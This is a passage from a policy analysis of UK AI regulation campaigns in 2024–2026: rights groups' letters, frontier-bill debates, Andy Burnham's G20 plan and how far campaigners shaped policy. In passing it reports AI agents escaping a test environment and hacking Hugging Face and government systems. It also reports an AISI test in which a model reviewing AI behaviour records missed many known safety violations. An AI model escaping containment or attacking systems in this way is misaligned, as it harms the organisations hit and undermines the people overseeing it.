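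Five of the speakers asked for rules on developers or tests of powerful models, which are closer to Labour's promise than to Holmes's bill. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, wanted compulsory pre-release tests of high-risk AI and a date for the government's consultation. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, had written a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body so that a future government could not close it overnight, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot.

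Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the technology minister, replied that AI has so many uses that regulators should oversee most of it "at the point of use", because they understand their own sectors. In January the government had written to 19 regulators asking them to publish plans for safe innovation with AI. She also mentioned the government's planned bill on regulation for growth, which would create sandboxes across the economy. Holmes had also proposed sandboxes, but alongside audits and an authority to look for gaps. Clement-Jones feared that, after a successful trial, ministers could permanently suspend the laws they had relaxed for it.

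Holmes asked Lloyd what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. She answered a different part of his question, saying that consistency is not always the most important aim because an energy regulator, for example, also has to think about reducing carbon emissions. She gave no date for a consultation.

Harper asked why the government had dropped its "original commitment to legislate for a cross-sector approach". Labour had promised a law only for a handful of developers. Because Harper asked about a cross-sector law, Lloyd could answer by explaining why a general law was a bad idea. Clement-Jones had made a similar mistake when he cited the manifesto and then asked for a cross-sector framework. Watson described the promise correctly, asking why ministers had abandoned the promised rules on the most powerful models, but got no separate answer.

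### The letter to the Home Secretary in July 2024

Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, coordinated the first of the rights groups' letters to the new Labour government. Seventeen organisations signed it on 26 July 2024, nine days after the King's Speech. They included Liberty, Big Brother Watch and the Runnymede Trust, which works on racial equality, as well as several small groups that monitor the police. Statewatch's *UK artificial intelligence rules must protect rights* (2024) reproduces the letter.

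The signatories wanted the government to ban biometric surveillance and "predictive policing", in which the police use data to guess who will commit crimes or where crimes will happen. They argued that police records reflect past discrimination, so a system that learns from them will send officers back to the same communities. For other police systems, they asked for a public register, independent assessment, a written explanation by a human and a clear way to challenge a decision.

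The signatories quoted the King's Speech on requirements for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models" and asked ministers to make rights in policing a priority within that law. The bill was poorly suited to this because a program that ranks neighbourhoods by burglary risk can be small and simple, and a law on the most powerful models would not cover it. They also wrote to Yvette Cooper, the home secretary, who was responsible for the police but not for the AI bill. But the government had announced no other AI law that they could try to widen.

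### The joint letter to Andy Burnham

By September 2026 the rights groups were campaigning for much broader AI regulation. In *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026), Open Rights Group called for human rights rules on all public sector AI, with support from a Labour, a Liberal Democrat and a Green MP. The title of Liberty's *The harms are here* (2026) sums up the rights groups' disagreement with people who worry mainly about future systems.

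On 17 November ten people wrote to Burnham, with a copy to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Open Rights Group published the letter on 1 December. The signatories asked for a human rights-based AI bill that, at a minimum:

1. places compulsory duties on everyone involved in AI, from development to use;
2. prohibits AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights;
3. guarantees an independent regulator with enough power and money to hold people to account;
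4. ratifies the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights;
5. contains no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

Nine of them lead or hold senior posts in campaign groups and charities, including Jim Killock of Open Rights Group, Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, Shameem Ahmad of the Public Law Project and Zoe Bantleman of JUSTICE. Privacy International and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children online, were also represented. The one academic was Professor Gina Neff, who runs the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. Only Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch had also signed the 2024 letter.

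The first three demands closely follow the recommendations of the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The fourth needs rewording, because in Britain the government ratifies treaties and a bill can only put them into effect. But it was well chosen, since Lloyd had told peers in June that Britain led on this convention. The fifth demand is the most ambitious, because governments often exempt national security from AI rules. The convention itself allows this, so Britain could ratify it and still exempt the intelligence agencies.

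The signatories also complained that the government had not yet answered the committee, though its answer had been due three days earlier. They suspected that the silence reflected an approach that "systematically overlooks the human rights implications of AI technologies". The delay was short and governments often answer committees late, so Narayan's admission that he had not seen a study of the gaps in AI law is better evidence for their suspicion.

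### Two petitions

In *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026), Open Rights Group asked the public to support the campaign. By 18 September 2026, 114 people had signed, against a target of 500. More than 200,000 people have signed ControlAI's statement for the public, though not all of them are British.

The petition's organisers wrote that Labour had promised to "regulate AI" and that Keir Starmer had given in to pressure from large technology companies. The phrase "regulate AI" makes the promise sound much broader than it was. The organisers wanted ministers to ban predictive policing, mass facial recognition and AI decisions on asylum and welfare, and to give people more control over what social media platforms show them, none of which Labour had promised.

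Asplen-Taylor's petition on Parliament's website, *Government to support the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, asked ministers to back Holmes's bill. Ministers normally reply to any petition there that reaches 10,000 signatures. Open Rights Group ran its petition on its own website, where ministers would not have to reply however many people signed.

### Researchers and the promised bill

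AI researchers have signed many public letters about the technology, but they do not appear to have published one to British ministers about the promised frontier bill. In The Entrepreneurs Network's *open letter on the data use and access bill* (2025), dated 12 May 2025, AI founders, investors and academics instead asked Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, to resist amendments on copyright. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) also wrote to a minister, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, but they did so as the directors of a government body.

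The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, published on 12 September 2024, is the nearest thing to a collective view from researchers. Its six authors include Helen Margetts and Robert Trager of Oxford University, and the institute also consulted people in industry and universities. Contributors included Gina Neff, Jack Clark of Anthropic and policy staff from Microsoft and Meta. Not everyone involved agreed with every point.

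The paper relied on press reports that ministers wanted the bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to make AISI an arm's-length body. It supported independence for AISI but argued against making it a regulator, because companies might then stop cooperating with its researchers. It was more cautious about making the commitments binding, arguing that the models of 2024 posed limited risks to security and that not every voluntary pledge would translate easily into law.

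### The case for starting with the most powerful models

The main supporters of a narrow AI law do not base their case on speed, although a law for a handful of companies ought to be easier to draft and pass than one for every employer, council and police force. The Tony Blair Institute warned ministers not to rush, and accepted a narrow bill only as a first step. It wanted a timetable for laws on other risks and more money for existing regulators, which had been given £10 million for AI while AISI was to receive £400 million by the end of the decade. It also thought "AI bill" would be a misleading name for something so limited.

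Oli Ritchie, a Labour supporter who has written on British AI policy, made a more confident case in 2026 in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. He thought the 2024 promise had relied on dangers that were still hypothetical, and that Mythos had made them real. He wanted a new regulator for the largest models, with compulsory tests before release, alongside the existing rules on how people use AI.

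His best argument is that only a model's developer can fix some problems. If a model is easy to trick into ignoring its safeguards, the developer can repair it once for the thousands of businesses that build products on it. Those businesses cannot repair it themselves, so there is little point in regulating only them. He compared this with cars, where the law covers both how people drive and whether the manufacturer fits seat belts.

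A narrow law could also address present harms as well as future catastrophes. One of Ritchie's examples is a chatbot that starts sexual conversations with children. He also worried about larger dangers, such as models that help people make biological weapons. He called AISI a fire alarm in a building with no sprinklers because it can warn of a danger but cannot order a company to act.

### The harms that a frontier law would miss

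The rights groups' examples mostly concern decisions about individuals. In their letter to Burnham, they cited systems that had led to Black people being refused housing and welfare, and others that officials use in deciding asylum claims. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, and about cameras that scan people's faces in public without their consent.

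Better frontier models would not necessarily prevent any of this. An employer might buy recruitment software that uses a well-tested model, then set it to favour applicants who resemble its current staff. A regulator that checked only the model would miss the fault, which lies in the employer's instructions. Writers at the Tony Blair Institute made the point more generally, writing that many risks depend on how people build a model into a larger system and what they use it for.

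A broad law does not automatically cover the dangers at the frontier either. Three cases show how differently the proposals would work.

| Case | Holmes's bill | Ritchie's regulator | The rights groups' bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A council's system wrongly suspects a benefit claimant | The Authority could point out a gap in the law, but the council probably would not need an AI officer or audits | No help unless the fault lay in a very large model | Duties on the council and the developer, with a regulator to enforce them |
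| An employer's software unfairly rejects an applicant | The employer would need an AI officer and have to admit auditors | No help if the fault lay in the employer's settings | Duties on the employer and the developer |
| A new frontier model is dangerously good at hacking | The developer would have to admit auditors, but the bill contains no express power to stop the release | Tests before release, and possibly a ban | Duties on the developer, but aimed at human rights rather than security |

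Both sides cite a figure that 89% of the public support an independent AI regulator. Holmes, who attributes it to the Ada Lovelace Institute, uses it to argue for his AI Authority, while Ritchie uses it to argue for a regulator of the largest models. The figure is good evidence that people want AI regulated, but it doesn't show which companies the regulator should oversee.

### Contacts between the two camps

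Several politicians belong to both camps. Watson, who spoke in Holmes's debate, told peers that he supported ControlAI's campaign. Clement-Jones backed a moratorium on superintelligence in January and a cross-sector law in June. Baroness Kidron founded the 5Rights Foundation, one of the groups behind the letter to Burnham, and signed PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind. Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill and, six days later, called for a single AI regulator in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' announcement of its report.

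The organisations have kept their campaigns separate in public. Neither ControlAI nor PauseAI UK signed the letter to Burnham, which did not mention frontier models, superintelligence or Labour's manifesto. Two months earlier, ControlAI had written to Burnham asking him to back a ban on superintelligence. He received both requests for an AI bill in the same autumn, and neither group referred to the other's proposals.

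The Tony Blair Institute's paper, to which Neff and Anthropic's Clark both contributed, came closest to a shared position. It proposed a frontier bill first and a timetable for the rest, which might have satisfied many people on both sides. But none of its listed contributors came from a rights group, and the plan depended on the government keeping to the timetable. Ministers have failed to deliver even the first bill, which gives campaign groups good reason to demand everything at once.

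### Whether the split gave ministers a reason to wait

Ministers have not publicly blamed the delay on disagreement among campaigners. Lloyd talked about the expertise of regulators when Harper asked her in June to explain the change of policy.

The question of scope did delay the bill, however. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that ministers had put off a short bill on frontier models by at least a year to prepare a broader one that would also deal with copyright. The broader bill did not appear either. The rights groups probably had little to do with the decision to delay, which came while ministers and peers were in dispute over the use of creative work to train AI.

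The split was more useful to ministers for answering questions. When peers raised the promised bill, Leong and Lloyd both explained why a law for the whole economy would be difficult or unwise. Most of that reasoning does not apply to a law for a few developers. Peers who confused the two kinds of law, as Harper and Clement-Jones did, made this answer easier to give.

A joint demand for a frontier bill and a date for wider legislation would have been harder to deflect in that way, but the government would still have objected to regulating frontier models alone.

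## What ministers did and how much the campaigns explain

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham warned MPs that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. ControlAI had spent two years trying to get politicians to take that danger seriously. Burnham announced a plan for a global agreement and a Cabinet committee on AI, but no British law. It is hard to tell how much of this the campaigns caused, because in the preceding months AI agents had escaped from a test, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, the prime minister had changed and the government's own experts had become much more worried.

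### Four kinds of effect and the evidence for each

A campaign may change how much attention ministers give a subject, how they talk about it, what they commit to, or the law. Showing each of these effects takes different evidence.

| Effect | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Ministers raise the subject themselves or give a senior person responsibility for it | A reply to a question that a minister had to answer |
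| Wording | Ministers say something they used to avoid, and go on saying it | One sympathetic sentence in a debate |
| Policy commitment | A specific action with a date, a budget or someone in charge | A promise to keep the matter under review |
| Legislation | A clause in a government bill, or an amendment that ministers accept | A backbencher's bill |

Even good evidence of this kind shows only that something changed. A campaign is more likely to have caused the change if ministers acted soon after its request and copied an unusual detail from it. Its role looks smaller if other events explain the change more simply, or if governments that faced no such campaign did the same thing.

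### Concern about control under Starmer

Peter Kyle, Keir Starmer's first technology secretary, was already discussing loss of control in 2025. In a letter about the AI Security Institute (AISI), he cited an international report led by Yoshua Bengio and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", as well as from people who misuse them. ControlAI's staff quoted a similar remark by Kyle in their briefings, so at this stage the campaign was using a minister's words to make its case.

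Starmer's government later told Parliament that the possibility of losing control of AI "warrants close attention" and that many experts took it seriously, according to Hansard. In the same answer, the government described a fund of up to £15 million for research into making AI systems reliably follow human values. The fund was a policy commitment that placed no duty on any company.

These warnings came second to a more optimistic message. Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle, said in a speech at RUSI that failing to use AI in the national interest would be a "betrayal of British talent and British interests". She also said that if Britain retreated from progress, other countries would exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage.

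Ministers moved away from what campaigners wanted on legislation, first promising a law and later promising one only if necessary. When ControlAI's campaign passed 100 signatories, Kendall's department replied that AI was already regulated.

ControlAI's influence in this period is clearest in the two Lords debates on superintelligence, because ministers had to prepare replies on a subject they might not otherwise have addressed. Even there, the MI5 warning that Lord Fairfax quoted helped the campaign.

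### Burnham's first statements on AI

Burnham came to office without a known position on AI. On 3 July 2026, shortly before his appointment as prime minister, Naughton (2026) wondered in *The six principles of AI* whether Burnham had thought much about the subject and remarked that, if so, "he's been keeping it to himself".

Within weeks, Burnham gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at Cabinet meetings. Baroness Berger, one of ControlAI's most prominent supporters, told Fortune (2026) that this was "significant" and showed that Burnham had made AI a priority.

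Burnham gave his first notable answer on AI's risks at Prime Minister's Questions in September, when Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that "AI poses risks to our national security" but said it could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He said Narayan's promotion had "lifted the level of the conversation" in government and invited other parties to join it.

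This was a change in attention more than in wording. ControlAI's supporters wanted ministers to formally recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. Burnham, answering a question about access to one model, spoke about AI in general and gave the risk no formal status.

Burnham went further later that month, with a plan to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker a global agreement on AI, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 22 September in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. At the United Nations, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could help to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

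Yet the UK had not signed an international declaration led by Finland, Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. The declaration called for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory safety measures before release.

Not every department shared the new enthusiasm, either. On 28 September Lord Wood of Anfield answered a written question from Lord Goldsmith, a ControlAI signatory, about talks with other governments on superintelligence. In his reply, published by UK Parliament, he described AISI's work with its foreign counterparts and repeated that existing regulators should oversee most AI "at the point of use". He did not mention the G20 plan or use the word "superintelligence".

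### What Burnham announced on 30 November

Burnham made his fullest statement in evidence to the Liaison Committee. He called it "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript Byrne published. He was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement.

His four principles were human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks and the use of AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, and that developers should keep AI away from people who would misuse it.

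Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the summit he will host in November 2027. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Burnham also said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

These are policy commitments because they name a forum, a date and a person in charge. The Compact's requirements for governments are still undecided. A principle that people must keep control of AI is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, compulsory tests or a joint declaration with no penalties.

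Business Quarter reported that Burnham, when asked whether he would introduce an AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first. He acknowledged that the government's cyber security bill did not fully deal with AI and that safeguards might be needed before the 2027 summit, but he gave no timetable for a British law. If ministers wait for the summit, they will have at most 21 months before the latest date for the next general election.

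The government's domestic position had hardly changed. On 20 November, replying to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which wanted a wide-ranging AI bill, it emphasised the role of existing regulators. Burnham's language ten days later was new for a prime minister, but it was mainly about what countries should agree with each other.

### Disagreement over how far to go

In October Breese described a government struggling to agree on the scope of its AI rules, which fits ministers' mixed messages. At Labour's conference Burnham promised a "new global code" for AI. Breese reported that Narayan said at the same event that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. Narayan argued that the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model.

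John Buyers of the law firm CMS disputed the second point, saying Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains a model on their work without permission, but the developer is unlikely to be committing a crime. Developers can also train lawfully on licensed material or their own. Copyright law therefore makes development more expensive without prohibiting it, and the government was trying to fix the lack of data centres.

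Narayan sounded more open-minded in a letter on 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. He wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Narayan (2026) also denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and referred Byrne instead to an article he had published in The Times.

In December, days after Burnham called for independent checks on developers, the business secretary rejected a law that would require them. Both men could say they wanted checks and objected only to making them compulsory in Britain. An international plan appeals to a government in this position because ministers can agree that the risk is serious while putting off the argument about domestic law.

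### How the announcements compare with earlier requests

Campaigners had asked for versions of several of these measures before ministers adopted them.

| Government action in 2026 | Earlier request | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI minister attends Cabinet, July | Not a demand of the main campaigns | – |
| G20 plan, September | Lord Hunt's call for a moratorium, January; Sobel's article, July; ControlAI's letter, 11 September | Campaigners wanted a ban or a moratorium |
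| Proposed powers to inspect and test, October | Sarah Olney on powers for AISI, September 2025; ControlAI's draft bill, 7 September | Ministers could choose not to use the powers |
| Principle of human control, 30 November | Lord Fairfax's debate, January | Fairfax wanted to prevent superintelligence |
| Principles on incidents and outside checks, 30 November | Berger on independent tests, February; business committee report, 18 November | No legal duty |
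| Cabinet committee, 30 November | Not a demand of the main campaigns | – |
| British bill only after international principles | Labour's promise, and every campaign for binding rules | Postponed with no date |

The G20 plan comes closest to what campaigners requested. ControlAI's letter asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, and 11 days later the press reported that he would. But campaigners wanted the agreement to prohibit superintelligence, while Burnham spoke of principles and standards.

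A separate international campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, had asked governments to agree enforceable limits on AI by the end of 2026. Burnham's target is almost a year later and does not yet include enforcement. He also had the example of Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit. Burnham praised Sunak for setting up AISI.

Ministers took up much less of ControlAI's domestic agenda. In an early policy brief, ControlAI proposed licences for companies that supply large amounts of computing power and for developers who build applications on approved models. It also proposed that a regulator be able to prohibit dangerous abilities even in smaller models. The government has adopted no part of this licensing system.

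### The incidents and warnings of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Until then, campaigners had relied mostly on laboratory experiments and predictions by well-known scientists. They could now cite a real attack on an outside company, although it did not involve superintelligence.

Sobel used the incident to argue for his bill, and Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Breese reported that by early October agents from American laboratories had been linked to cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The business committee cited such incidents as a reason for its inquiry's conclusions, writing that agents had "broken out of test environments" and gained access to government systems.

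The warnings from Anthropic came in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and accused it and OpenAI of not acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. According to AJ Bell, Davey put his question to Burnham the same day.

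Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, then wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, calling for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". He said explicitly that he did not want a ban on innovation. His request is closer than ControlAI's to what Burnham later proposed.

The researchers' warnings were connected to the movement behind the campaigns. People who fear extinction from AI had been making the same argument for years, and some of them work at Anthropic. But ControlAI did not cause Coxon's resignation or make OpenAI's agents attack another company. It had spent almost two years preparing parliamentarians to see such events as signs of a larger danger, which probably made the political reaction quicker.

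Burnham told the Liaison Committee that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). ControlAI's list of supporters grew little over the same months. If support for the campaign stayed roughly level while the government's interest rose sharply, the campaign alone cannot explain the rise.

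### AISI's advice and the attack on a government department

Burnham's statement of 30 November drew on a letter dated the day before from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of AISI, and he read two passages from it to MPs. In the second, the directors wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

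The letter contained more evidence than Burnham quoted. Companies were already using AI to develop their next models, and Anthropic reported that AI had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported that there were "no known methods" of ensuring that a model always acts as its developers intend. It also reported that when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, by having it review records of AI behaviour, Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also read the reasoning of the model under review.

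AISI had been more cautious in December 2025, when it found that some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving". The House of Lords Library noted in its account of the research that experts still agreed existing systems could not undermine human control. Ministers received stronger advice in 2026 and responded more strongly, as one would expect if the advice influenced them.

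The subject became more urgent when a cyberattack forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, in the week before Burnham's appearance. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had helped. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

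Burnham credited his intervention to AISI, the companies and other leaders, but not to any campaign group. This is fairly good evidence that AISI's letter shaped the timing and content of his statement, but weaker evidence that the campaigns did not matter. Burnham had just refused to support ControlAI's bill, so he had little reason to credit the group, and it had briefed the prime minister's office before he arrived there.

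AISI's worries about access also help to explain the October proposal to let ministers inspect AI companies. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) notes that earlier in 2026 AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. By 25 September, reports suggested that both OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models. Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The government said AISI had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. But ministers who had relied on voluntary access now had a practical reason to want legal powers, whether or not campaigners asked for them.

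### A new prime minister and pressure from Washington

The change of prime minister made it easier to change course, because Burnham had not spent two years defending the delay. He could promote Narayan and announce a new priority without admitting that an earlier policy had failed. Cavanaugh and Singer argued in July that much would depend on his choices in his first few months.

But his arrival cannot explain the direction he took. The same authors expected that he would have to balance AI against public services, living costs and regional investment. In July he could just as easily have treated AI as a source of jobs for the north of England and left the risks to officials.

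Pressure from Washington worked against the campaigns and is the usual explanation for the bill's delay under Starmer, although the evidence comes mostly from anonymous Labour sources. The disagreement with Washington became public under Burnham. Hours before Burnham proposed global standards at the United Nations, Donald Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", Hits Radio reported.

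Burnham was therefore willing to disagree with Trump in a speech. A British law would be a bigger step, because it would place duties on American companies whose models Britain wants to use and test. The G20 plan avoids that step for now. But the G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member, so the Compact is unlikely to contain anything Washington firmly rejects. In November Burnham borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump, perhaps to suggest that the two governments were not so far apart.

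### Who met ministers

AI companies had far more contact with ministers than ControlAI did. lgonza and a co-author from Torchbearer Community compiled figures from official records for the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

| Measure | AI industry and its supporters | Others |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related meetings with ministers, all departments | At least 530 | About 1 for ControlAI |
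| AI-related meetings at DSIT | 314, or about five a week | None for ControlAI |
| Voices in DSIT's AI meetings | 8.7 | 1 |
| Google and DeepMind's meetings at DSIT | 37 | 28 for all non-industry voices combined |

According to lgonza, 12 AI organisations also employed consultant lobbyists, often from more than one firm.

The authors have ties to ControlAI, which give them an interest in presenting it as an underdog, but they took their figures from public registers, so others can check them. Some of the counts do not match. Dividing 314 industry meetings by 28 others gives a ratio of about 11 to 1, so the figure of 8.7 must come from a different way of counting.

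The registers also don't record what anyone said at these meetings or whether ministers changed their minds. A meeting about a new data centre is different from one about safety tests. The count omits informal contacts and meetings with special advisers, the political aides who often shape a minister's decisions. ControlAI's figure is low partly because it chose to concentrate on backbenchers, while the companies concentrate on ministers.

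The paper accepts that ministers are supposed to meet businesses, and that these meetings do not prove undue influence. But the meetings do mean that ministers heard industry's objections to a bill more often than the case for one.

The period also ends before Burnham took office, so the figures cannot explain his decisions. By November 2026, the companies' access to government could work in favour of intervention. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his statement. He told Byrne that some people in the companies had said intervention was needed because development was accelerating without adequate safeguards.

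### Industry's case for waiting

techUK, the trade body for Britain's technology companies, set out its priorities after the King's Speech of May 2026. In techUK's *The King’s Speech* (2026), it welcomed "pro-growth regulation" and did not ask for a frontier AI bill or discuss its absence. It praised the plan for sandboxes. If the trials have clear entry rules and successful products can become permanent, techUK argued, Britain can encourage new technology without weakening consumer protection.

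It mainly feared that Britain would lose its technological advantage to "more decisive competitors". It was also wary of passively accepting the European Union's approach to regulation. But it broadly supported the cyber security bill and wanted rules that were practical to follow.

One argument against an early AI law is that it would be hard to write well. Nobody in 2024 knew what the models of 2026 would be able to do, and a law aimed at the wrong danger would burden companies without making anyone safer.

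The Tony Blair Institute, whose paper on a narrow first bill drew on contributions from AI companies, also argued that legislation should come with public investment in AI research, particularly in computing power. Otherwise Britain might regulate an industry it was doing little to build.

Companies also argue that the UK is a fairly small market, so they can release a model later there, or not at all, if its rules are too onerous. Cavanaugh and Singer, who do not speak for industry, give this point some weight. They describe early access to models as valuable for security and growth, and think Britain's access depends partly on what it can offer in return.

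Events have weakened the case for waiting more than the case for keeping a law narrow. Ritchie pointed out that the best models of 2024 could barely search the web on their own, but Mythos had since found thousands of unknown security flaws, prompting the chancellor to tell banks to prepare for a major incident. The argument about access is also less convincing now, because companies began withholding models from AISI while Britain had no frontier law. The lack of a law therefore does not guarantee their cooperation, though a badly designed one could still make them less willing to help.

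### Which changes the campaigns caused

ControlAI is probably why the two Lords debates on superintelligence happened when they did. It also helped draft Sobel's amendment on emergency shutdown, which led Narayan to explain that ministers could order an organisation to isolate an AI model. Without the group's draft bill, the government would have had no reason in September to say that it opposed a ban on superintelligence. These effects were on attention and wording.

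The campaigns may have hastened the G20 plan, since the letter of 11 September named the same forum. But a speech to the United Nations usually takes longer than 11 days to plan, and any country about to take over the G20 presidency needs an agenda. The Finnish declaration is also a reason not to give ControlAI much credit. Finland was promoting human control of AI before Burnham adopted the phrase, although ControlAI's named national campaigns outside Britain are in Germany, Canada and the United States. Britain had not signed the declaration, even though ControlAI had recruited more than 90 MPs and peers there.

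The campaigns may also have made the October inspection powers easier to propose. Olney, several peers and ControlAI had all asked for ministers or AISI to have legal powers over developers, so the idea was already familiar when companies began to withhold models. The demand for a ban could also have helped by making inspections look moderate. When ministers rejected the ban, they said they were exploring narrower measures. The same contrast could hurt the promised bill if ministers present a few optional powers as the reasonable middle course.

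AISI, the companies and perhaps the business committee influenced the principles on incident reports and outside checks more than public campaigns did. Many experts had been recommending the same things, so it is hard to say who persuaded whom.

Other measures would almost certainly have come without a campaign about superintelligence, because a government under attack would do most of them anyway. The cyber security bill was already before Parliament, and it covered data centres before Sobel tried to amend it. Narayan told MPs in May that ministers had included data centres because of the cyber risks they faced, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services such as schools and hospitals. The government also ordered a review of every department's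 cyber defences after the DWP attack.

The rights groups have had even less visible effect on government policy. Ministers answered the Joint Committee on Human Rights three days after ten campaigners and experts wrote to Burnham to complain about the delay. The letter might have brought the reply forward by a few days, but the government still preferred existing regulators to a new law.

None of the campaigns secured the promised frontier AI bill. They may have stopped ministers from quietly dropping it, since MPs and peers kept quoting the manifesto and asking for a date. Ministers have never formally withdrawn the promise, but governments have reasons to avoid announcing a broken promise even without a campaign.
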